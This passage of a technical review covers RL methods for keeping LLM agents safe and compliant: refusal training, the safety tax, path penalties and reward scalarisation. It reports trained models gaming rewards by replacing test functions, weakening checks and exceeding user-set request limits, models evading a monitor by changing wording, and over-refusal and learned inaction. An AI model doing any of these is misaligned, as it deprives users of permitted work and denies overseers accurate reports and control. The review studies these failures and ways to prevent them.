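*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's next model, which combines the two approaches. NVIDIA trained it jointly on groups of tasks that have similar response formats and take similar effort to check, and kept separate stages for other tasks. NVIDIA also moved instruction training to the start. In 2025, the unified model had done much worse when instruction training came before preference training, but the base model and much of the recipe have since changed.

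The new recipe also adds on-policy distillation, in which the policy writes responses and learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives them. The teachers are the best checkpoints for each domain from earlier in the same run. Yang and colleagues use distillation to recover benchmark losses, so later training stages evidently do cause some losses. The finished model scored 82.9% on IFBench, compared with 71.5% for another NVIDIA model built on the same pretrained network, but this compares two whole recipes and doesn't isolate the effect of any one change.

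NVIDIA includes safety examples in the supervised stage of this model, alongside examples for software and terminal agents. Their inclusion doesn't show whether refusal or constraint compliance persists after the agent training that follows.

### Training on verified instructions

Prompts that set constraints on the response most closely match the behaviour a developer wants to protect. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses a training set of about 22,000 such prompts, with an average of 6.2 constraints each. Python code checks constraints on length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judges the rest, such as whether the style is formal. Each of the two checks gives a score of 1 only if the response satisfies every constraint of that kind, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

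Peng and colleagues chose this combination after testing how often different verifiers picked the better of two responses. Code alone was right 48.6% of the time, QwQ-32B alone 37.4%, and the two together 58.1%, so even the best verifier was far from reliable on this test. (Scores below 50% are possible if a verifier gives both responses the same mark and a tie counts as an error.)

The two models trained with GRPO were the supervised version of TULU 3, an open assistant, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. SysBench tests whether a model follows instructions in the system message, while GSM8K and Omni-MATH test mathematics.

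| Test | TULU 3 SFT, before → after | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (%) | 68.4 → 84.5 | 59.9 → 75.6 |
| SysBench (%) | 33.2 → 54.7 | 16.9 → 26.5 |
| GSM8K (%) | 78.8 → 83.4 | 87.0 → 90.0 |
| Omni-MATH (%) | 11.4 → 12.4 | 35.0 → 33.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (%) | 36.4 → 36.0 | 54.3 → 54.8 |

Compliance improved considerably, and general ability hardly changed. The SysBench gain is especially relevant because system messages often contain the standing limits on what an agent may do, and none of the training prompts was of this type. These results don't show how far such gains carry over to agents' actions.

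Reinforcement learning also had room to improve the starting models. The share of IFEval prompts they answered successfully at least once was over 20 percentage points higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one.

VerIF trains instruction following in a separate stage, with no task prompts in the mix. Peng and colleagues suggest adding it to existing recipes, and their results suggest this would do little harm to the model's other capabilities. But they measured only what the training adds to a finished model, so it remains untested how well VerIF preserves instruction following while the model is also being trained on a different reward.

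### AlphaAlign: refusal with a reward for usefulness

*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) trains a model to refuse harmful requests using only a harmful-or-benign label on each prompt. The model first reasons about whether the request is safe and then answers. A program detects refusals by searching the final answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Refusing a harmful request earns a reward, and refusing a benign one incurs an equal penalty. Format checks also verify that the reasoning and the answer appear in the right places.

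For benign prompts, a preference model also scores the answers. The method measures how many standard deviations each score is from its group's average and adds that number to the reward only if it is positive. Without this floor, a weak but honest attempt could receive a lower reward than a refusal. For example, if the penalty for refusing is 1, an answer 1.5 standard deviations below average would lose 1.5 without the floor and nothing with it.

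The training data consisted of about 3,000 harmful and 3,000 benign prompts, plus a small set of safe and unsafe prompts that look alike. Zhang and colleagues used PPO and needed fewer than 200 updates. In the table, WildGuardTest and PAIR show the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer, and CoCoNot shows the percentage of benign prompts handled correctly. The last two columns give changes in points.

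| Model | WildGuardTest | PAIR | CoCoNot | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 31.6 → 6.4 | 67.7 → 4.6 | 88.9 → 91.3 | −0.1 | +4.4 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 14.0 → 2.4 | 10.8 → 0.6 | 88.9 → 91.3 | −2.1 | −8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 27.1 → 0.3 | 44.4 → 0.2 | 96.3 → 93.1 | −1.6 | +2.9 |

Attacks succeeded much less often on all three models, without the large rise in over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) that a pure refusal reward would encourage. The Llama model lost 8.3 points in mathematics, although the paper describes AlphaAlign as maintaining or improving general ability. The largest model also became slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

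The refusal check is a crude phrase match, so an answer that apologises and then gives the harmful information could receive the reward, and a helpful answer containing the words "I cannot" could receive the penalty. The evaluation applies the same check before passing responses to a safety model, so it may miss some of the mistakes that the training reward encourages.

AlphaAlign's prompts include no maths or coding tasks with an outcome reward. Like VerIF, AlphaAlign shows that reinforcement learning can add a behaviour with modest resources, but it does not show that the behaviour persists when the training mix also includes tasks that reward something else.

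### The safety tax on reasoning

Researchers often call an alignment tax that comes from safety training the *safety tax*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" impose. The gains in VerIF and in two of AlphaAlign's three models are reason to doubt that the tax is inevitable, but it can be large.

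Huang and colleagues measured it on s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made by supervised fine-tuning. They trained the model further for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions. One version used short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and the other used longer reasoning from the SafeChain dataset.

| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
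| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals made the model almost completely safe but left it worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. Training on SafeChain lowered reasoning accuracy by seven points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. On a third model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

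The short reasoning in the examples may have taught the model to stop thinking early, but how closely the examples match the model's own writing may matter more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites another study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off. SafeChain's text came from a model in the DeepSeek-R1 family, and a 32-billion-parameter relative of that model lost only one point on the science questions after training on it. Huang and colleagues suggest the closer match as an explanation, though the 32-billion-parameter model also gained less safety than s1.1-32B did.

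Huang and colleagues modelled their two-stage procedure on R1's training, but their safety stage contained no reasoning problems and used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. R1's last stage is relevant here because DeepSeek continued to refine reasoning during it. The results show how much a separate supervised safety stage can reduce reasoning ability, but they are much weaker evidence about the effect of mixing safety prompts into reinforcement learning.

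### SAVeR²: safety and reasoning in the same update

Sun and colleagues tested such a mix on smaller models that had learned to reason by imitating R1. Their method, SAVeR², uses both harmful prompts and reasoning problems in each training update. GPT-4o grades responses to the harmful prompts on four points: whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether any part of the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. Responses to the reasoning problems are checked separately for correctness.

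Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues give the model a short supervised warm-up on 100 safety prompts. They then estimate how difficult each remaining prompt is for that model, discard the easiest tenth and choose mostly prompts of medium difficulty. Training on randomly chosen prompts failed to converge, whereas training on the selected ones was stable. This selection makes sense for improving safety quickly, but an anchor also needs some easy prompts, because they cover behaviour the model already has and could lose.

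The method also alters the update when safety and reasoning conflict. Let $g_s$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the safety loss and the reasoning loss. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient:

$$g_s^{\text{new}}=g_s+|g_s\cdot u|\,u,\qquad u=\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|}.$$

For example, if $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_s=(-0.5,1)$, the corrected safety gradient is $(0,1)$. The correction removes only the part of the safety step that would have raised the reasoning loss. When the gradients don't conflict, the safety gradient doesn't change. In the paper's formula, the trainer then adds the reasoning gradient to the update, but the paper's pseudocode applies only the corrected safety gradient.

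The next table shows what each part contributed on the 7-billion-parameter model. The StrongReject column gives the percentage of harmful requests, with and without attacks, that the model handled safely. The last column combines the safety of the model's reasoning and of its answers on the Beyond Safe Answers benchmark.

| Training | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | StrongReject | Beyond Safe Answers |
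| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.8 | 39.8 | 50.2 | 31.7 |
| Safety prompts only | 90.6 | 30.1 | 98.3 | 61.9 |
| Both kinds of prompt, without the gradient correction | 90.6 | 32.5 | 98.9 | 68.7 |
| Full method | 93.1 | 33.7 | 99.6 | 78.0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that both mixing and the gradient correction protect reasoning, but their results only weakly support this. Mixing alone did not improve the MATH-500 score. It raised the LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points, or four problems out of 166, which is less than the test's sampling error of nearly four points. With the full method, the model still scored six points below the starting model on LiveCodeBench, so the claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong. The mathematical guarantee behind the claim covers only the immediate effect of very small training steps on the reasoning problems in the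 batch.

Still, general ability changed little overall. The average score over five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge went from 45.9% to 47.4% for the 1.5B model, from 65.5% to 64.8% for the 7B model and from 73.4% to 73.8% for the 14B model. Ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward lowered the average by between one and four points. Both methods harmed general ability much less than the supervised safety training in Huang and colleagues' experiment, although the models and tests differ. This fits the earlier finding that training on a model's own text causes less forgetting.

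Sun and colleagues also trained the full R1 model this way. The share of its reasoning that passed Beyond Safe Answers rose from 38.0% to 73.0%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

### Over-refusal and the need for benign prompts

The other main drawback of safety prompts is that they can make a model refuse harmless requests, which capability tests don't measure. A model can keep its skill at mathematics and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process. Sun and colleagues measured such refusals on three sets of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones. Training on harmful prompts and reasoning problems raised a 7B model's average refusal rate from 4.7% to 47.7%.

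Reasoning problems did not prevent over-refusal, probably because an equation looks nothing like a dangerous request. Sun and colleagues therefore added harmless prompts that look dangerous, and rewarded the model for recognising them as safe and giving a useful answer. Over-refusal fell to 22.3%, still nearly five times its original level. The average safety score on two tests of harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

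The two best results come from different versions of the model. On both of those tests, the headline safety scores for SAVeR² match those of the version without benign prompts, which refused almost half of the benign requests. A fair comparison of safety methods requires safety and over-refusal scores from the same trained model. SafeChain, for instance, had an over-refusal rate of only 2.0% in this comparison but scored 59.3% on safety.

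Constraint training can produce a similar mistake. A model that has learned to make few external requests might do so even when the user has allowed many, and so finish less of the work. The remedy would be to include the same tasks with a generous limit or no limit, and reward the model for making full use of the requests it is allowed.

### When the task reward favours breaking the limit

None of these experiments adds safety or instruction prompts to a run in which the task reward favours breaking a rule. In the API task from the first section, the added prompts would have to counteract a reward that is 0.292 higher for exceeding the limit. Prompts with harmful chat requests or word limits would not change that difference, so they could help only if what the model learns from them transfers to the API task.

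A developer could go further and add copies of the API task itself, graded on compliance instead of work. Suppose a share $s$ of the API prompts are such copies, with a reward of 1 for keeping to the limit and 0 for exceeding it, and the policy can't tell them from the originals. In GRPO, the division by the group's spread makes the two rewards equally strong in opposite directions. Compliance then rises only if more than half of the prompts are graded on compliance. If the trainer doesn't divide by the spread, the condition is

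$$s\cdot 1>(1-s)\cdot 0.292,$$

which requires a share of only about 23%. At that point the mix does much the same as a penalty on the task attempt, but it spends nearly a quarter of the API attempts on prompts that give no credit for the work.

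## Subtracting a penalty when a task attempt breaks a rule

A developer can leave the task prompts unchanged and deduct points from any attempt that breaks a rule, even if the result is good. This deduction is called a *path penalty*. It doesn't depend on transfer from other prompts, but it requires a checker that can recognise the violation.

Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with such a penalty on the API tasks and several related kinds of work. All of these tasks reward some violation most highly, but each also has a compliant way to reach the basic goal. The penalised reward is

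$$R_{\text{task}}(\tau)-\lambda\, I(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the full record of an attempt, $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty, and $I(\tau)$ is 1 if the attempt broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise. Correcting a violation later in the attempt doesn't cancel the penalty. Shen set $\lambda=1$ and gave the model no examples of compliant solutions, so it had to find them by trial and error.

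### How large the penalty must be

Let $V_c$ be the highest reward that a compliant attempt can earn, and $V_s$ the highest reward that a violating attempt can earn. The penalty leaves $V_c$ unchanged and lowers $V_s$ to $V_s-\lambda$. Complying is therefore the better strategy when $V_c>V_s-\lambda$, or

$$\lambda>V_s-V_c.$$

In the API example, the penalty must exceed 0.292. With $\lambda=1$, the reward for a violating attempt falls from 1.000 to zero. In a GRPO group with two attempts of each kind, the compliant attempts get an advantage of +1 and the violating attempts get −1, the reverse of their advantages without the penalty.

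This condition compares the best possible attempts, but training compares the attempts that the policy actually makes. Suppose the best compliant attempt earns 0.7 and a violation earns 1.0, so a penalty of 0.4 is large enough in principle. In a group with two violations and two compliant attempts that earn 0.5 and 0.7, both violations earn 0.6 after the penalty. This is the group average, so their advantage is zero, while the weaker compliant attempt gets −1.41. A penalty of 1 would give the violations −0.97 and the compliant attempts +0.65 and +1.30. Developers should therefore set the penalty well above the minimum, especially early in training, when the model's compliant attempts are still poor.

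The condition also assumes that the reward from a violation is limited. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) objects to penalties because an agent with an unbounded reward may always find a violation whose reward exceeds the penalty. It proposes instead to estimate future reward and future violations separately, then choose the most rewarding action among those that lead to the fewest violations. Shen's task rewards are bounded, as are pass-or-fail rewards, so the objection applies mainly to open-ended measures such as profit.

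### When the checker misses violations

Shen's checker sees every violation. If a checker catches a violation only with probability $p$, the average penalty is $p\lambda$, and the condition becomes

$$\lambda>\frac{V_s-V_c}{p}.$$

If the gap is 0.3, the penalty must exceed 0.3 with a perfect checker and 1.5 with a checker that catches one violation in five. If $p=0$, no value of $\lambda$ helps, because the violating attempt keeps its full reward.

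False alarms raise the required penalty further. If the checker also penalises compliant attempts with probability $q$, the penalty must exceed $(V_s-V_c)/(p-q)$. With $V_s-V_c=0.3$, $p=0.2$ and $q=0.1$, it must exceed 3. If the checker flags compliant attempts as often as violating ones, no penalty is large enough to favour compliance.

GRPO makes poor detection harder to overcome because it divides by the spread of rewards in each group. Take a group of eight attempts in which one breaks the rule and the other seven earn equal rewards. If the checker misses the violation, that attempt's advantage is +2.65. If the checker catches it, the advantage is −2.65, and a larger penalty doesn't change that. So the update discourages the violation on average only if the checker catches it more than half the time. When four of the eight attempts break the rule, the checker must catch about a quarter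 of violations. At $p=0.2$, then, no penalty works in groups of eight, even though by the formula above, any penalty over 1.5 would be enough. Larger groups reduce the problem, and a trainer that doesn't divide by the spread avoids it.

*Steering RL Training*, a blog post on training Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems, describes a real run in which the penalty was too small for the checker. The model could cheat by replacing the function that tested its code. It almost never cheated before training, but after 200 updates without a penalty it did so on about 79% of test problems. With a penalty based on a perfect checker, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

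With a checker that was only 90% accurate, cheating averaged 15% across three runs, because the model learned to cheat in one of them. A response that passed the tests earned 3.5 points, and an honest failure usually earned 0.5 for correct formatting. The penalty took 3 points from a cheating response, so a detected cheat earned the same as an honest failure. Since one cheat in ten went undetected, cheating earned 0.8 on average, and the behaviour spread. By the formula, the penalty needed to exceed 3/0.9, or 3.33. The post proposes a penalty of 4, which would lower the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but warns that a larger penalty also does more damage when an honest response is wrongly penalised.

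The value of $p$ can also fall during training, because the penalty pushes the model toward violations that the checker misses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* warns that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. *HACKTRACE* (2026), for example, trained Qwen3-8B on coding problems and subtracted a monitor's suspicion score, between 0 and 1, from the reward for passing visible tests. When the monitor relied on word frequencies, the model evaded it by changing its wording.

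The same paper shows how much the monitor matters at a fixed penalty weight. Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. Late in a longer training run, with a weight of 1, the paper's own monitor reduced this to 0.0%, and 21.3% of all attempts passed honestly. With a competing monitor trained on the same labels, 50.9% of passing solutions cheated and 12.5% of all attempts passed honestly. However, the competing monitor did better at a weight of 0.5.

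### What the penalty preserved and what it cost

Shen tested three models on the same 24 API tasks under two limits, with two attempts at each task under each limit. The user allowed few external requests under the restricted limit and enough to do all the work under the expanded limit. A *profitable violation* is an attempt that breaks a rule and earns more than any compliant attempt could.

| Limit | Measure | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
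| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted | Finished without a violation (%) | 72.9 | 25.0 | 91.7 |
| Restricted | Profitable violations (%) | 12.5 | 70.8 | 0 |
| Restricted | Real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Expanded | Real work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Expanded | Completed all the work (%) | 62.5 | 97.9 | 89.6 |

After training with the penalty, the model complied more often than before training, whereas without the penalty it complied much less often. It still broke a rule in four of the 48 restricted attempts, but none of those violations was profitable, so they may have been mistakes.

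The expanded limit gives the fairer measure of how much the penalty reduces capability. Under the restricted limit, the penalised model did 0.219 less work than the model trained on task reward alone, but much of the other model's extra work came from requests the user hadn't allowed, which the penalty is meant to prevent. Under the expanded limit, both models could do all the work with allowed requests, and the difference was only 0.034. Training on task reward alone had raised work by 0.165 under this limit, so the penalty removed about a fifth of that improvement.

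Some of that loss may be excess caution. The penalised model stayed within the old limit in three of the 48 expanded attempts, while the model trained on task reward always exceeded it. Usually, though, the penalised model adapted well. It produced both runs in the opening example, with nine and 17 requests, while working on the same jobs under different limits.

In the software-repair tasks, the model could raise its score by weakening the checks or reusing an outdated test report. Training on task reward alone lowered actual repair from 0.926 to 0.208 under the expanded limit. With the penalty, the model scored 0.813 and broke no rules in 48 restricted attempts. The penalty preserved most of the base model's repair ability but did not improve it, so Shen's claim that the penalty supports gains in both capability and compliance fits the API tasks better than the repair tasks.

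Shen ran enough test attempts to distinguish the penalised API model from the one trained on task reward. But the results cover only one trained model of each kind, so we can't tell how much they would vary if Shen repeated the training.

### Learned violations are harder to remove

Shen's long run suggests that a penalty may be needed even if the task reward and a rule rarely conflict in ordinary training data. Only a quarter of the tasks in that run had restricted limits. Besides the API violations described earlier, the model committed profitable violations in 83.3% of restricted attempts on a second kind of task, in which it divides a budget between periods. Meanwhile, it achieved a perfect score of 1.000 on API tasks with an expanded limit.

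This run had no penalty on any task. Many developers would have checkers for only some tasks, but Shen didn't test whether penalties on those tasks could prevent violations on the others.

Waiting until violations appear to add the penalty also has a drawback. Shen continued training a model that had already learned to violate the limits, with and without the penalty. The table shows how many of 48 restricted attempts broke a rule afterwards, and how much real work each model did under the expanded limit. "Workshop" is the budget task in a different setting.

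| Task | Violations, task reward only | Violations, with penalty | Work, task reward only | Work, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API | 44 | 34 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Budget | 43 | 31 | 0.661 | 0.767 |
| Workshop | 46 | 35 | 0.678 | 0.734 |

The penalty barely reduced capability here, but the model still broke a rule in 71% of API attempts, compared with 8% for the model that had the penalty from the start. The two experiments may differ in the amount of training, so the gap isn't a precise measure of the effect of adding the penalty later.

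GRPO probably explains part of the difficulty. When every attempt in a group breaks a rule, the penalty lowers every reward equally, so it cancels out when the trainer subtracts the group average. Only differences in task reward remain, and the update favours the violations with the highest task reward. If a model breaks the rule in 92% of attempts, about half of its groups of eight contain no compliant attempt. The base model, which breaks the rule in 27% of attempts, almost never produces such a group.

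Shen's penalty is also the same size for one violation as for ten, so once a model has exceeded the limit, the penalty gives it no reason to stop making requests. Deducting separately for each violation would score attempts with fewer violations higher than those with more, which would provide some training signal even in groups where every attempt breaks the rule.

### Compliance under new limits and in other kinds of work

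A penalty is more useful if the model learns to respect limits in general, not only the one it trained on. Shen first tested the API models on 24 new tasks with different allowances and wordings. Across 288 restricted attempts, the base model committed 10 profitable violations, the model trained on task reward committed 135, and the penalised model committed one. When the user allowed more requests, the penalised model's work was almost as good as that of the model trained on task reward (0.981 versus 0.987).

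The next table covers larger changes. The resource-trained models were trained on API and budget tasks. In the release tasks, a model must process data and publish a result, but the owner changes the required evidence or approvals partway through. The figures are the percentage of attempts that broke no rule. For a release task attempt to count, the model also had to finish the work.

| Training tasks | Test | Base model | Task reward only | With penalty |
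| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource | API tasks with a separate limit for each account | 65.6 | 18.8 | 84.4 |
| Resource | Release tasks | 67.2 | 53.1 | 89.1 |
| Resource | Release tasks with changing permission to use a vendor | 42.2 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
| Resource | Release tasks in public services | 27.1 | 33.3 | 45.8 |
| Software repair | Budget tasks | 37.1 | 25.8 | 37.1 |

The most impressive result is on ordinary release tasks, where the penalised model complied much more often than the base model, even though neither resource task involves outdated evidence or approvals. All three models did all the real work, so the penalised model didn't comply simply by doing less. Violations can also transfer, since training on task reward made the model less compliant on the release tasks.

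Transfer was weaker elsewhere. When the tasks combined changing evidence rules with changing vendor permissions, the penalised model complied 11 percentage points more often than the model trained on task reward, but with only 64 attempts each, the difference could be due to chance. The penalised model still broke a rule in almost half of its attempts. Among the models trained on software repair, the penalised model was no more compliant than the base model on budget tasks. The penalty had prevented the decline in compliance caused by task training, but it had not taught the model to respect limits more broadly.

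All of these tests use environments that Shen built with similar tools and checks. He also ran the resource-trained models on BAITBENCH, an external test in which a model can cheat on machine-learning tasks. He describes two cases of cheating by the model trained on task reward but gives no violation rate for any model. It is therefore unknown whether the penalty reduces violations in environments built by other people.

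### Penalising the action instead of the whole attempt

Shen's penalty lowers the score of an entire attempt. GRPO then gives every token in that attempt the same advantage, so the penalty discourages the useful steps along with the violation. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) instead attaches the penalty to the action that broke the rule. Its examples of violations include phoning a customer outside business hours and deleting data without checking it first.

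The method has an outcome channel, which rewards the attempt for completing the task, and a path channel, in which a program checks each action and the situation just before it. If the action breaks a rule, the program puts a penalty of $-\lambda$ on that action's tokens. If the action meets an outstanding requirement, such as verifying a customer's identity, it receives a credit of $+\beta$. The trainer normalises the channels separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward doesn't outweigh the rarer path signal. In a related experiment on file-handling tasks, combining the same rewards and penalties into a single total doubled the number of attempts the model needed to learn.

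To explain when the path channel helps, Li and Shi consider a reward $R=O+\beta\Phi$, in which $O$ is the outcome and $\Phi$ is the path score. Its variance within a group is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\mathrm{Var}(O)+\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)+2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi).$$

When every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, $O$ is constant, so the first and last terms are zero. The group can still provide a signal if the path scores differ. Suppose all eight attempts succeed but two run a destructive command. The path score gives those two an advantage of −1.73 and the other six +0.58, so the update favours succeeding without the destructive command. The advantages are the same if all eight attempts fail.

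The variance of a group's rewards shows whether the group gives a training signal, but not whether that signal favors following the rule. If attempts that break the rule receive $\Delta$ more outcome reward and a path penalty of $\lambda$, the variance of the summed reward is proportional to $(\Delta-\lambda)^2$. This is zero when $\lambda = \Delta$ and positive otherwise. Training reinforces violations when $\lambda < \Delta$ and compliance when $\lambda > \Delta$, so Shen's condition is still necessary wherever breaking a rule increases the outcome reward.

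Li and Shi mostly study rules they describe as outcome-neutral, meaning that breaking them doesn't determine whether the task succeeds. But they also say that such violations often raise the apparent success rate, which would mean the rules aren't entirely neutral. A neutral rule is easier to enforce with a penalty, because the penalty doesn't have to outweigh a gain from breaking the rule. Their results are therefore weaker evidence than Shen's about rewards that favour violations.

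### Fewer harmful commands, but a weak test of capability

In Li and Shi's simplified system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained on outcomes alone broke a rule in nearly every attempt. With the path channel, nearly all attempts broke no rules, and task success remained high for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The reliability of the averages is uncertain because the figure's heading lists three repeated runs and its caption lists five.

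They also trained Qwen3-4B on TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer system. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

| Measure | Outcome reward only | With path penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed (%) | 12.2 ± 7.6 | 9.7 ± 6.0 |
| Violations per attempt | 3.71 ± 0.52 | 0.66 ± 0.63 |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 4 | about 13 |

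The penalty reduced violations by a factor of more than five, and the agent didn't achieve this by becoming passive. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalty makes the model less capable. The model rarely completed a task under either reward, and the results vary so much between runs that the penalty could have halved the success rate without producing a clear difference. Li and Shi acknowledge that they still need to test the method on a model that can do the tasks.

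A software-repair experiment tests the claim that an agent can learn from the path channel even when every attempt fails. The 8-billion-parameter agent solved essentially none of the problems, with or without the path channel. It took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt when trained on outcomes alone, compared with 6.5 and 11.4 in two runs that added the path channel. Penalised actions, such as repeating a failed command, became rare in those runs. Part of the increase in productive actions was inevitable because the path channel gave credit for running tests and making edits. The fall in penalised actions is better evidence for the claim.

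Li works at Pine AI, which has an interest in the method's success because its assistant makes phone calls and handles accounts for users. He and Shi say that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction. Both facts, along with the inconsistent run counts, make independent replication more important, though neither fact means the results are wrong.

### How a penalty can teach a model to do nothing

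An agent that takes no actions breaks no rules about actions. If a successful attempt is worth 1 and an idle one is worth 0, an agent that succeeds with probability $s$ and incurs $m$ penalties on average earns

$$s-m\lambda.$$

With $s=0.1$ and $m=0.5$, trying is worse than doing nothing once the penalty exceeds 0.2. The agent could learn to act without violations, but it may stop acting before it does. A penalty can therefore be too large as well as too small. The risk that the agent stops acting is greatest early in training, when it seldom succeeds and often makes mistakes.

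Li and Shi produced this failure in a theorem-proving experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They penalised each invalid proof step and gave no reward for finishing a proof. The success rate fell to essentially zero in all three runs, because the model could avoid errors by not attempting proofs. When they added credit for progress, one run reached a perfect success rate, but the other two still collapsed. All the runs with rewards and no penalties continued to solve problems.

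*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties early in training can discourage an agent from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help.

Even with an outcome reward, a penalty can teach a model to avoid actions the task requires. Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated airline customer service and penalised breaches of generic rules, such as making a change without confirming it first. The model stopped making risky changes, including the ones customers needed, and its reward collapsed within a few updates.

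Shen's penalised model, by contrast, met the minimum goal in every restricted API attempt. His tasks give partial credit for compliant work, and the base model already finished without a violation 73% of the time. So from the start, the model had a rewarded alternative to breaking a rule or doing nothing.

### Li and Shi's four design rules

Li and Shi draw four rules from these successes and failures:

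1. Penalise a specific action that a program can verify, and not a lack of progress. An agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and never train on the penalty alone.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the model learns what to do as well as what to avoid.
4. Make sure the model sometimes produces the compliant action early in training, and that it can't earn the credit by gaming the check.

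To satisfy the last rule, they start training with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. These demonstrations can be essential. In one experiment, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but left the file unchanged. The base model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule, so every method based on rewards alone scored zero. After a single demonstration, the model learned to complete new versions of the task perfectly.

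Here, imitation supplied behaviour that the penalty and credit could then strengthen. The full RLVP method therefore combines a penalty with a small amount of supervised training. When Li and Shi left out the credits and demonstrations, the penalty didn't reliably produce both compliance and success. Imitation might also help with Shen's partly repaired models, whose groups may often contain no compliant attempt, although neither study tested this.

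The full recipe also phases out the path channel once the model consistently follows the rule. This can keep the model from becoming overcautious, and it may be safe when the rule has no effect on the outcome. It would be risky in Shen's API task, where removing the penalty would restore the original reward for breaking the limit.

### Rules that a program can check

Both studies depend on rules that the developer knows before training. Shen built the limits into his environments. Li and Shi chose most of their rules by hand, but reduced this work for the file-handling tasks by labelling each tool as observing, changing or verifying something. Three general rules based on these labels and on the system's error messages worked almost as well as the handwritten ones. This approach helps with procedural rules, such as testing a change before submitting it, but not with a user's individual requests.

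A language model could judge violations that no program can check, but Li and Shi had little success with this. In a customer-service experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, they compared penalties from a program with penalties from the model judging its own actions. The model caught every violation, but about 6% of the actions it flagged were not violations. Agents trained on its judgements never completed a task and averaged 0.94 violations per attempt, compared with 0.38 for agents trained on the program's penalties. Li and Shi call the program decisive in every run, but the agents trained with it had an average success rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.47, which is consistent with one run succeeding and two failing. Agents in this experiment had no outcome reward either, so it combined an unreliable judge with the conditions that encourage inaction.

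For the airline tasks, Li and Shi replaced the generic rules with accurate ones taken from the airline's policy, such as a ban on changing a basic-economy reservation. This prevented the collapse, and average reward rose from 0.10 to 0.35 over 20 updates, but training on outcomes alone raised it more, from 0.09 to 0.50. The policy rules identified changes that the airline prohibited but not which of the permitted changes a customer wanted, and a rule that did so would have to contain the answer to the task.

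## Combining several rewards by weights, normalisation and constraints

Each penalty in the previous section had a size that a developer chose in advance, such as Shen's deduction of 1 for breaking a rule. Choosing that number is one case of a more general problem. A model may earn separate rewards for finishing the task, staying safe and using the right format, but each update needs a single advantage for each attempt. *Scalarisation* turns several rewards into one number, usually by a weighted sum:

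$$R=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\dots+w_nr_n.$$

The ratio between two weights determines how much of one reward offsets a given amount of the other. If the task reward has a weight of 1 and each violation subtracts 0.5, the policy would learn to stay within the limit in the API example, where exceeding it gains 0.292, but to break a limit on any task where doing so gains 0.6. A fixed weight therefore sets how large the gain must be for the policy to break a limit, but it doesn't set how often violations happen.

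A weighted sum can also rule out a compromise that the developer would prefer. Suppose a policy could learn one of three strategies for the API task.

| Strategy | Requests over the limit | Work completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 0 | 0.60 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.75 |
| Reckless | 8 | 1.00 |

If the reward subtracts $\lambda$ for each excess request, the middle strategy beats the careful one only when $\lambda<0.0375$, and beats the reckless one only when $\lambda>0.0625$. No value satisfies both conditions, so the middle strategy is never the best. At $\lambda=0.05$, the careful and reckless strategies tie. A policy that used each of them half the time would average four excess requests, the same as the middle strategy, and complete 0.80 of the work instead of 0.75. But it would make eight excess requests in half of its attempts, which is a poor result if the user can tolerate four but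 not eight.

### Adding rewards before or after normalising them

GRPO divides rewards by their spread within each group, so it matters whether the trainer adds the rewards before or after that division. The usual recipe adds them first. For example, four attempts at one task might each earn 0 or 10 for the result and 0 or 1 for safety.

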